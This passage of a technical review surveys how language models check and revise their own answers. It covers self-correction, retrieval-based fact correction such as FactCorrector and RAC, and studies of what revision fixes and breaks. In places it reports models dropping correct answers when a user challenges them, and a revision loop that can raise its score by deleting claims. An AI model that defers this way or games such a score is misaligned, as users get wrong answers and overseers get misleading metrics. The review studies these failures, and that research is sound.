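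The system then calculates the probability that each claim is true given the whole graph. It labels a claim "True" if the probability is above 0.5 and "False" if it is below. A claim without any links stays at exactly 0.5, so the system labels it "Unverified".

An invented calculation shows how this works for the height. Suppose the museum page contradicts "31 meters" with a certainty of 0.9. One simple way to encode this is to give the combination "page true, claim true" a weight of 0.1 and every other combination a weight of 0.9. The total weights are then:

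- **Claim true:** 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108
- **Claim false:** 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.900

The claim's probability is 0.108 ÷ 1.008, or about 11%. If we add a travel blog that has a starting probability of 0.6 and supports "31 meters" with a certainty of 0.8, the new link gives "blog true, claim false" a weight of 0.2 and every other combination 0.8. The claim's probability rises to about 18%, so it is still labeled "False", whereas a plain vote between the two pages would have been a tie.

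The reviser receives the false and unverified claims with the related evidence. It corrects the false claims and leaves out the unverified ones. FactCorrector then scores the new answer by its share of supported claims. It keeps the revision only if this score has risen, and repeats the process until the score reaches a set target or stops improving.

The rule blocks revisions that lower the score, but deleting a claim can raise the score as much as correcting it. Once the lamp claim is gone, the lighthouse answer scores 100% whether the reviser corrects the height or deletes it. If the checker misreads a source, a harmful revision can also raise the score.

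| Design | Source of evidence | Lamp claim, if no source mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification | The model's own knowledge | Depends on the model's new answer |
| RARR | One passage per question | Usually stays |
| RAC | One search for the whole answer | Stays |
| FactCorrector | Searches for each claim, combined in a graph | Removed |

### Checks that need no model judgment

An ordinary program can test some claims by running code against tests, recalculating a total or looking up a value in a database. If Port Ellery kept a register of its buildings, a program could compare the draft's figure of 31 meters with the registered height.

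*SoK* describes VeriFin, which checks financial claims using companies' filed data and a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. This result doesn't show how many correct claims VeriFin would reject. A solver also can't recognize a claim that is true but misleading.

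Rules can also limit what a model-based reviser does. In CounterRefine, a model decides whether to keep or revise a short answer, and a program then checks each proposed revision. For example, the program rejects a new date if no part of it appears in the evidence the model cites. When it rejects a revision, it keeps the draft answer. Huang and Deng note that a revision can pass this check and still be wrong, because a matching word or number may belong to a different fact.

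Even a database lookup requires translating the sentence into a query. If a language model writes the query and selects the pier lighthouse instead of the one the sentence describes, the program will return exact data about the wrong lighthouse.

### A deployed example: Microsoft's groundedness correction

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service includes such a check. According to Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a developer submits the draft and the source documents, and can specify whether the task is a summary or an answer to a question. A fast mode only labels the text as grounded or ungrounded, while a slower one explains the problem. An optional correction feature, in preview, returns a revised text.

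katelynrothney (2024), in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, describes the steps on Microsoft's blog. An ungrounded sentence triggers a new request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the source. If the source contains nothing related, the system may remove the sentence. Otherwise, the model rewrites it to match the source before the user sees the original.

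In one of Microsoft's examples, a draft gives a patient's name as Kevin, and the service changes it to Jane to match the source. In another, a user asks for the current interest rate. The draft gives 5%, but the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." This matches the source's figure but omits the date, so a user who asks later may mistake an old rate for the current one.

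Microsoft optimizes the service for English. It advises developers to keep their sources accurate and up to date. The documentation gives expected outcomes for its examples but not how often the service removes unsupported claims or introduces errors, so a builder would have to measure both.

### Choices for the builder

Using the same model to draft and check is simple, but the model may accept its own mistakes. Jin and colleagues had six models judge wrong answers to medical image questions, with the source of each answer hidden. All six accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models. After adjustment for each model's general leniency, the odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was the model's own.

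Checking with a different model does not always work better. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But that was not significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different ones. A cheaper outside model did no better than Opus. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't measure how readily Opus accepts its own mistakes.

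A checker can also be the same model that wrote the answer, if it is given new evidence. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lets the checker open the source files, run code and work in a fresh session. It also gives the checker verification instructions. Without them, a checker with the same access achieved only about half the improvement in choosing the best of ten attempts. Agreement among the attempts was not a reliable sign of correctness. In one set of tasks, 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong.

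The builder also has to choose whether to check the answer claim by claim or as a whole. Checking claims separately makes it easier to find evidence and limit edits, but it can't detect what the draft left out, so VeriHarness also compares the whole answer with the task's requirements. Splitting adds little for answers of a few words, such as those CounterRefine handles.

Each additional round can fix more errors but can also introduce new ones, as the earlier calculation showed. Extra rounds also multiply the number of model calls and searches, which already varies widely between methods for a single pass. CounterRefine adds one model call and two or three searches. The factored version of Chain-of-Verification needs one call per question plus two, so three questions take five calls after the draft, or eight with the separate comparisons.

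Li and Flanigan, who developed RAC, compared it with other methods on biographies, running those methods themselves. They measured how long each method took and how much text it processed, relative to generating the answer without a check. One of the other methods, CRITIC, searches and revises repeatedly.

| Check | Time | Tokens (units of text processed) |
|---|---|---|
| RAC | 3.9 times | 3 times |
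| CRITIC | 10 times | 21 times |
| RARR | 70 times | 21 times |
| EVER | 150 times | 13 times |

The computation FactCorrector needs rises especially fast with answer length, because it compares every claim with every retrieved passage. If it retrieves five new passages for each claim, an answer with three claims needs about 45 comparisons (3 × 15), while one with 18 claims needs about 1,620 (18 × 90). Scoring the revised answer requires another set of comparisons. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained a smaller model that makes the correction in a single call, but it increased the share of supported claims less than the full procedure did on their main dataset.

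## Checks that give the model no new evidence

The simplest check is to have the model review its own draft. This adds no document, search result or test, so researchers call it intrinsic self-correction. It can still help because a mistake is sometimes easier to spot in a finished answer than to avoid while writing, but the model has to judge the draft with the same knowledge it used to write it.

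### From early optimism to a narrower claim

*Self-Refine* (2023) describes a loop that needs three prompts and no training. One model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it to address the comments, repeating the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. In the paper's examples, a chat reply about table tennis becomes more engaging and a piece of code becomes faster. Neither example requires the model to detect a false statement.

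Results were less encouraging on reasoning problems, where an answer is right or wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that accuracy sometimes fell after revision.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the conflicting results published up to May 2024 and found no major study that showed successful self-correction through prompting alone on general tasks. Some of the favorable studies had used the answer key to decide when to revise, which a deployed system can't do. Others had started from needlessly weak drafts. *Self-Refine*, for example, used poor instructions or mislabeled examples in some of its draft prompts, but suitable ones for the revision. Similarly, studies of harmful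 language told the model to avoid such language only when it revised. A better first prompt might have produced the same improvement without any check.

Kamoi and colleagues also point out that a second pass requires extra computation, which a builder could use in other ways, such as having the model answer the question several times independently and returning the most common answer. Many studies compared the revised answer only with the draft, so they could not show that revision was the best use of the extra calls.

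### Gains and losses in 29 models

Zhang's arithmetic results, described earlier, come from a much larger test of 29 open-weight (downloadable) models, published in September 2026. The tasks were BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), GSM8K (arithmetic problems) and Corr2Cause (judging whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Some models lack results for some tasks, which leaves 82 combinations of model and task. The table counts the changes in accuracy across these combinations, based on Zhang's full results.

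| Task | Combinations | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose | No change | Fell by more than 1 point | Rose by more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 14 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Overall, accuracy fell in 39 combinations and rose in 38. The results were worst on BoolQ, where every model's drafts were already at least 77% correct. Many of the changes there were tiny, but losses of more than one point outnumbered gains of that size eight to two.

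For a few combinations, Zhang also reports how many answers changed in each direction. The break-even accuracies below are calculated from those counts.

| Model and task | Accuracy of drafts | Fixes | Correct-to-wrong changes | R | H | Break-even accuracy | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
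| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 96 | 40 | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 301 | 50 | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92% | +11.2 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The one with the lower harm rate lost accuracy because its drafts were much better, which left fewer wrong answers to correct and more correct answers to spoil. OLMo-3.1-32B corrected a smaller share of its errors than Llama-3.1-70B did on the same questions, but it gained accuracy because it changed few correct answers.

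The panel excludes commercial frontier models. Zhang could recheck only two of the GSM8K results against paired records of individual answers, so the counts for the others come from summaries.

### When the scorer cannot read the answer

Some measured fixes may not be corrections. A scoring program has to extract the final answer from the model's text, and it usually marks a response wrong if it can't find one. If a draft hits its length limit before giving an answer and the revision gives the correct one, the scorer records a fix, even if the model was about to give the same answer in the draft.

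In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated the change in accuracy among cases where the scorer could read both the original and revised answers from the change due to answers that became readable or unreadable. Revision appeared to raise Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 14.5 points, but less than one point came from cases with two readable answers.

An answer that becomes readable could also contain a real correction. To test this, the researchers kept the reasoning the model had already written and forced the model to finish with one of the permitted letters. The apparent gain then fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. The remaining gain may be a real improvement, or the forced ending may have helped the model in some other way.

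Unreadable answers can also make revision look harmful. Revision lowered Qwen3.5-2B's GSM8K score by 21.3 points when the prompts often caused the revised answer to hit the length limit. The drop was 1.7 points after the researchers repaired the prompts and allowed longer answers.

When Chen, Qu and Wang counted only readable pairs, most models with 4 to 12 billion parameters hardly changed their answers, and the net effect was close to zero. Qwen3.5-4B was an exception on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, where it gained three points. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed more answers and lost accuracy in five of six tests. Two far larger models, Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B and Hy3, had a net change of exactly zero in all five of their tests. These results are only exploratory, because the scorer could not read 22% to 49% of the drafts.

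The same problem may have inflated the arithmetic gains in Zhang's study. In that study, 40.9% of Qwen2.5-72B's GSM8K drafts were correct, but Yang and colleagues measured 95.7% accuracy for the same model and dataset, a gap that a difference in ability can't explain. One of Zhang's GSM8K runs, with a different model, limited each answer to 256 tokens, which is short for a worked solution. If Llama-3.1-8B had a similar limit, some of its 381 fixes probably finished an answer that had been cut off rather than correcting a mistake.

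Making an answer readable is still useful if another program has to process it. But a longer output limit or a stricter answer format may achieve that without a second pass, in which the model could change a correct answer.

### Asking for doubt

The wording of the request affects how many answers change. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ drafts. Two encouraged the model to keep its answer, two encouraged it to switch, and one asked for a neutral double-check. Because the drafts were identical, any difference between the results came from the revision step.

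All five instructions lowered average accuracy. Those that encouraged switching more forcefully led the model to fix more wrong answers, but the number of correct answers it changed to wrong ones rose by more. The neutral instruction lowered accuracy the least. It was fairly cautious, telling the model to change an answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Zhang gives no margins of error for the five averages, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

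A cautious instruction can also prevent almost all revision. On GSM8K, Zhang told OLMo-3-7B to treat its previous answer as the default and to replace it only if it found a specific contradiction. The procedure kept the draft answer in 1,301 of 1,319 cases, which explains why revision neither fixed nor broke any of this model's answers.

Expressing doubt about a model's correct answer can make the model abandon it. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, tested ten models on seven classification tasks. After each answer, a simulated user challenged the model in one of five ways, and the model could keep its answer or change it. The paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy the FlipFlop effect.

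| Challenge | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 points |
| The user disagrees and claims a PhD in linguistics | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 points |
| The user reports that a teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 points |
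| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 points |

The often-quoted averages from this experiment, 46% of answers changed and a 17-point drop in accuracy, combine all five challenges. The question "Are you sure?" alone changed 27.3% of answers and lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. The drops from the other four challenges partly reflect deference to a user who disagrees, which is a different problem from poor self-checking.

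Models changed wrong answers more readily than correct ones, so a change was some evidence that the original answer was wrong. Accuracy still fell because most drafts were correct, and because a model can replace one wrong answer with another when there are more than two options. The models date from 2023, and they differed widely even then. Averaged over all five challenges, GPT-4 changed 10.4% of its correct answers and Claude 2 changed 53.4%.

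But an extra turn doesn't always change the answer. In the no-information control described in the section on designing a paired test, none of 33 answers changed.

### Finding an error and repairing it

The recovery rate depends on two steps, detection and repair. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that detection is usually harder, because models can improve an answer when they receive reliable feedback but rarely produce such feedback themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite similar work by Tyen and colleagues, in which models could correct a reasoning error when told where it was but had difficulty finding it.

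However, a model can have an error's location and still fail to fix it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four small open-weight models and also found that the main obstacle was noticing errors. Even with the location, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

A hint that gives the wrong location for an error can make correction less successful. Li asked three models to find the faulty step in their own wrong solutions, then gave them that location as a hint for the correction. GPT-3.5 Turbo's recovery rate fell from 26.8% without the hint to 15.5% with it, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek-Chat corrected 8 of its 30 errors with the hint and 5 without it, a difference too small to interpret. The hints may have directed the models to the wrong step.

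Several attempts helped more than a hint. When Li allowed up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 67.9% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 60.8%, but DeepSeek-Chat only 20%. Li put only wrong solutions through these rounds. In a deployed system, nobody knows in advance which drafts are wrong, so correct ones would go through too, and some could be changed to wrong ones.

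### The blind spot for a model's own errors

Models often correct an error in a user's message but leave the same error in their own text. Tsui (2025) measured this difference in *Self-Correction Bench* by planting identical errors in both places. In the simplest cases, either the user or the model states that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model then continues the conversation.

Tsui defines the blind spot as one minus the ratio of a model's success rate when the error is in its own text to its success rate when the error is in the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer in 28% of cases in the first condition and 80% in the second, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open-weight models was 64.5%. These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they failed to correct in their own text.

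This figure overstates how many real errors a builder could catch by presenting a draft as someone else's text. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When Tsui presented these as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The planted errors include simple slips that any of the models could recognize, while a model's own errors more often come from something it doesn't know or understand.

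In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) changed only the label for a statement's source. They took a wrong intermediate claim from the model's own reasoning and repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected none of the wrong arithmetic claims when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected 86.7% when they also appeared as a stored memory. Relabeling significantly increased rejection in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, although each combination had only 30 cases.

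The relabeling made errors visible but did not improve the final answers. Models often worked out the right result anyway, without mentioning that an earlier step was wrong. The technique is therefore more promising for a check that flags errors than for one that only replaces the answer. Relabeling also doesn't always remove a model's preference for its own mistakes. In the medical image experiment by Jin and colleagues, models accepted their own errors more readily even when the source was hidden.

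When Tsui added just the word "Wait" after the planted error in the model's own text, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. But the main comparisons in both experiments used only wrong claims, so they don't measure how many correct claims a model would reject after the same intervention.

### Where looking again helps

Self-checking is most likely to work when verifying an answer is much easier than producing it. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of a list of politicians born in New York, which the model can check one name at a time. Chain-of-Verification makes use of this difference in difficulty. A sentence that must contain five given words is also easier to verify than to write, because the model only has to look for each word.

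Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested the idea on satisfiability problems, logic puzzles in which the model must make each variable true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. Finding such a combination can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors, averaged over five models.

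They also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. They report each type of change as a share of all cases. The next table gives recovery and harm rates calculated from those shares for two of the models. "Gemini Pro" means Gemini 3 Pro Preview, except on Humanity's Last Exam, where it means Gemini 2.5 Pro.

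| Task | Model | Accuracy of drafts | R | H | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Gemini Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | +3.0 |
| Satisfiability | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +18.0 |
| BBEH, open answers | Gemini Pro | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | +1.4 |
| BBEH, open answers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 14% | 24% | +3.2 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini Pro | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | +1.1 |
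| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 |

On the satisfiability problems, neither model lost a correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, both appear to gain slightly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 17 of its 22 correct answers and gained 22 on other questions. Many of its original correct answers were probably guesses, and revision may have replaced them with new guesses. Gemini Pro fixed 17 wrong answers there and changed 15 correct ones to wrong, which is no clear improvement.

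Results on the individual BBEH tasks also suggest that ease of checking matters, since tasks whose answers two language models rated easier to verify tended to benefit more. Averaged over the five models, accuracy rose by 10.1 points on counting objects, which was rated relatively easy to verify, and fell by 4.3 points on recommending movies, which was rated hard.

Part of the gain on the satisfiability problems may come from better instructions. The draft prompt only asked for a combination that satisfied all the conditions, while the revision prompt told the model to check each condition in turn. Kamoi and colleagues' objection about weak first prompts may therefore apply here too. An ordinary program can also check such a combination exactly, so developers have little reason to rely on the model's own judgment for this kind of task.

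A second look can also improve weak drafts, but those are the drafts most likely to improve with a better prompt or a longer output limit. A builder should try those changes first and then measure whether a second look still helps.

### Models trained to correct themselves

Training can make self-correction more reliable than prompting alone. Kamoi and colleagues found that it worked on many tasks when developers had large training sets, often with more than 100,000 examples of feedback. Zhang points to two more recent methods, SCoRe and S2R, which use reinforcement learning to reward the model for successfully correcting its answers.

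Training on smaller datasets has reduced specific failures. Tsui fine-tuned a model on 5,306 examples of error correction and reduced its blind spot by 76%. Laban and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on artificial conversations in which a user challenges an answer, and this reduced the model's loss of accuracy after a challenge by 60%.

Many recent models receive training of this kind before a builder adds a check. These reasoning models write a long solution before they answer, often revising it along the way. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in sets of training examples. The typical example contained none in four ordinary sets, but in two large sets written by reasoning models it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

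If a model has already corrected its easy errors while drafting, a separate check has less to fix. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason for Gemini Pro's small gains. But the effect varies by task. In Zhang's results, a second pass lowered Phi-4-reasoning-plus's score by 0.6 points on BoolQ but raised it by 7.3 on Corr2Cause.

There is little evidence on the newest models. Stav and colleagues provide the clearest counts of both fixes and correct-to-wrong changes for recent commercial models, but the strongest model they tested was a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Liu and Meng measured harm rates for models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6. A limited search found no published test that reports both fixes and correct-to-wrong changes for the flagship models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

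## Checks that bring in evidence: what they fix and what they break

A check that consults sources can correct errors about facts the model never learned, which rechecking the draft without sources cannot do. But it can also delete or alter correct claims. Most studies of such checks report precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Precision can rise when a check corrects unsupported claims, deletes them, or adds supported ones, so it is hard to interpret without a count of claims.

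### Chain-of-Verification: fewer wrong names and fewer right ones

Chain-of-Verification consults no outside source, but its first results show both a gain and a loss. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested Llama 65B on 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" and checked the names it gave against Wikidata. Another 55 questions came from Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. In the "two-step" variant, the model answers all its verification questions in one prompt that leaves out the draft, whereas in the factored variant it answers each one in a separate prompt.

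| Questions | Version | Correct items per answer | Wrong items per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplaces | Draft | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Birthplaces | After two-step check | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Birthplaces | After factored check | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Categories | Draft | 0.55 | 4.05 |
| Categories | After factored check | 0.52 | 1.52 |

On the birthplace questions, the two-step check raised precision from 17% to 36%. Over all 56 questions, wrong names fell from about 165 to 38, but correct names also fell, from about 33 to 21. So at most 64% of the correct names survived, and fewer if the final lists included new correct ones. On the category questions, the factored check removed more than 60% of the wrong items and almost none of the correct ones.

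The check can also add correct answers. On 418 questions that each had several short answers, the factored variant raised precision from 40% to 50% and recall, the share of the expected answers that the model gave, from 38% to 46%. All these drafts came from a 2023 model and were mostly wrong, so the check had many errors to fix and few correct answers it could spoil.

### RARR and its successors on better drafts

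Li and Flanigan also measured accuracy when they compared RARR, CRITIC, EVER and RAC on biographies. They had the models write with and without search results in the prompt. The accuracy score is the percentage of facts that a scoring model found to be supported by Wikipedia.

| Drafting model | Sources while drafting | No check | RARR | CRITIC | EVER | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 78.9 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 93.3 | 88.2 |
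| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 93.4 | 85.5 | 92.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 92.7 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 92.9 |

RARR hardly changed the scores of drafts written without sources. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had sources, RARR lowered its score by 7.9 percentage points, far more than the margins of error. These scores don't show whether RARR preserved the meaning of the drafts, because an edit that deletes a correct fact can leave the score unchanged.

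Giving GPT-3.5 Turbo the sources before it wrote raised its score by 14.5 points, and no check after drafting raised it more. EVER came within 0.1 points of that gain but was the slowest method. For GPT-4o, however, EVER and RAC each did better than supplying sources in advance.

In tests on three small open-weight models, RAC helped much more when the models drafted their answers without sources. About half of the facts in those drafts were correct, and RAC raised the scores by 30 to 32 points. When the models drafted with sources, about 90% of the facts were already correct, and RAC raised the scores by about one point.

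The ranking of the methods also depends on the task. EVER did best on GPT-3.5 Turbo's biographies, but it lowered the same model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, when the drafts had sources. The loss was 11.5 to 17.6 points, depending on how the evaluators compared the answers with the reference answers.

### FactCorrector: higher precision in longer answers

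Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested FactCorrector, published in January 2026, on 200 answers from VELI5, a dataset of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. About half of the dataset's answers are popular ones written by people. The rest were written by a Mixtral model that was instructed to make them false.

The four versions of FactCorrector each used a different language model and received the same drafts. The model that ran the check also scored the answers before and after the check. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the average precision and the average number of claims.

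| Model that checks and scores | Precision | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% → 97% | 11 → 19 | 2.4 → 0.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70% → 93% | 8 → 15 | 2.4 → 1.1 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 74% → 93% | 8 → 10 | 2.1 → 0.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62% → 84% | 8 → 15 | 3.0 → 2.4 |

Precision for the same drafts ranged from 62% to 78% depending only on which model scored them. That 16-point spread compares with gains of 19 to 23 points from correction. FactCorrector also keeps only revisions that its own assessor scores higher, so the results partly measure how well the method raises that assessor's scores.

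The corrected answers were longer, so some of the gain in precision may come from added claims rather than corrections. With GPT-OSS, a typical draft had five supported claims and three unsupported ones. Adding seven supported claims and correcting nothing would have raised precision to 80%, close to the 84% that FactCorrector reached. Granite added only about two claims, which by the same calculation would account for just 5 points of the 19-point gain.

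In one example, a draft claimed in three sentences that no rainbow would form if sunlight were polarized. The correction fixes the main error, but it runs to ten sentences and adds many new claims, including details about reflection inside raindrops and polarized sunglasses.

The researchers also had each model rewrite the answer from memory, without any evidence. This reached 95% precision with Llama, 91% with Mixtral and 94% with Granite, all within two points of FactCorrector. It was clearly worse only with GPT-OSS, at 72%. Some of the planted errors were probably easy enough to correct without a source. For example, one draft said that Bitcoin's creator stayed anonymous by using his real name.

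In the paper's own tests, the difference between FactCorrector and its rivals is significant at the usual 5% level in only 25 of 48 comparisons. The paper nevertheless concludes that FactCorrector significantly outperforms all its rivals across datasets and models.

### True claims and accurate drafts

The check was run on 100 true claims to see what happens when nothing needs correcting. Each claim came with one passage that supported it and one false passage that contradicted it. Another model, DeepSeek-3.2, judged whether each claim kept its meaning after the check. The table gives the percentage that did.

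| Model | FactCorrector | RAC | CRITIC | Rewrite from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 87 | 87 | 41 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60 | 77 | 31 | 17 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 78 | 73 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66 | 89 | 9 | 37 |
| Granite 4.0 Tiny | 97 | 84 | 77 | 40 |

Depending on the model, FactCorrector changed the meaning of 3 to 40 of the 100 true claims. The judge also counted a claim as changed if it lost an important detail, so these figures are not strictly harm rates. The test was also unusually hard because every claim was paired with a false passage that contradicted it. Even so, precision alone can be misleading. Llama's rewrites from memory scored 95% precision on VELI5 but kept the meaning of only 17% of these true claims, probably in part because the prompt forbade copying the original answer.

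The AskHistorians set is closer to ordinary use. It contains 200 history questions answered by Llama 3.3 70B, and most of the answers were already accurate. The "one search" method rewrites each answer using only pages found for the question. All figures are precision in percent.

| Model that checks and scores | Draft | FactCorrector | RAC | CRITIC | Rewrite from memory | One search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
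| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 92 | 92 | 87 | 89 | 89 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 84 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 82 | 82 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 89 | 90 | 85 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 69 | 67 | 77 | 67 | 42 | 67 |

The four rival methods lowered precision in 11 of 16 cases, left it unchanged in three and raised it in two. This fits the break-even rule, since accurate drafts leave little to fix. The paper's statement that all the rivals made the answers less factual is too strong, because RAC matched FactCorrector with Llama and beat it by ten points with GPT-OSS.

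RAC's gain with GPT-OSS came with a loss of supported claims, as the average answer shrank from 18 claims to 12. By the same rough calculation as before, unsupported claims fell from about 5.6 to 2.8 per answer, and supported claims fell from about 12.4 to 9.2. When GPT-OSS rewrote answers from memory, they grew to 42 claims and precision dropped to 42%.

FactCorrector's result with GPT-OSS is uncertain. Precision fell from 69% to 67%, which the method's acceptance rule should have prevented, but a separate table of relative gains shows no change. The GPT-OSS and Granite rows in that table are identical, including every standard deviation, so one was probably copied from the other by mistake.

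### A human count of fixes and losses

The most informative FactCorrector result comes from a small human study in which annotators checked each claim in 30 VELI5 answers against the evidence. The drafts averaged 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones.

| Claims in the draft | Outcome | Share | Per answer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Corrected | 67.4% | 1.6 |
| Incorrect | Not corrected, or corrected badly | 26.4% | 0.6 |
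| Correct | Preserved | 60.9% | 2.7 |
| Correct | Partly preserved | 9.2% | 0.4 |
| Correct | Not preserved | 27.7% | 1.2 |

FactCorrector corrected about 1.6 claims per answer and lost about 1.2 correct ones. If a lost claim counts as much as a fix, the check helps when drafts are less than about 71% correct. These drafts were about 66% correct, so the check had a small net benefit. If partly preserved claims also count as losses, the threshold falls to about 65% and the net benefit disappears.

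This calculation may be too severe, because a missing claim usually does less harm than a false one. Some of the lost claims may also have been irrelevant to the question, since the annotators rated only 72.4% of the correct claims as fully relevant. On the other hand, the "incorrect" group includes claims that FactCorrector had merely failed to verify. Results varied widely between the answers, and there were only 30 of them, so the average shares for correction and preservation are uncertain by about 14 and 13 points in either direction.

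### A check that almost never intervenes

A very cautious check can avoid these losses but fix almost nothing. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) tested a method called MECV on 100 news summaries. Of these, 43 were faithful to the article and 57 contained a small planted error, such as a wrong name, date or number.

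MECV compares each claim with the article, Wikipedia and web search results. Two models from different developers rate how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method revises a claim only if the average rating is above 0.5.

The method left all 43 faithful summaries unchanged. But the average factuality score of the 57 false summaries rose only from 67 to 69 out of 100, even though the checkers had the first 2,000 characters of the article. When Xie and Ni used Llama 3.3 70B to extract and rewrite the claims, the method made no edits.

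The MECV paper compares MECV's average factuality score of 82 on all 100 summaries with 60 for RARR. The RARR score comes from an earlier paper, and the summaries in the MECV test scored 81 before any correction, so nearly all of MECV's apparent advantage was already in the drafts.

Human ratings were more favorable. On a five-point scale, three evaluators gave 50 summaries an average of 3.72 for factual reliability before the check and 4.08 after it. That gain is hard to reconcile with how few summaries MECV changed. If it edited one in ten, the edited summaries would have had to gain 3.6 points on average. The evaluators may have given different ratings to identical texts.

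### PANINI-DR: checking findings during research

A research system answers a complex question in steps, and an early error can make the later steps useless. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. If the system identifies the president as Ronald Reagan instead of Jimmy Carter, it may calculate the age correctly but for the wrong woman.

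PANINI-DR, published in October 2026, checks the answer to each subquestion before using it in the next step, rather than checking a finished draft. A separate verification agent decides whether the cited passages support the answer and rule out plausible alternatives. If they don't, it sends feedback to the agent doing the research.

Turali and colleagues measured the effect of verification by running the system with and without it on the same questions. Both versions used the same language model, documents and research tools. For MoNaCo, whose answers are often lists, the scores are F1, which combines precision and recall.

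| Questions | Without verification | With verification | 95% interval for the gain | Median prompt tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (150) | 57.3 | 73.3 | 8.0 to 24.0 points | 453,000 → 1,042,000 |
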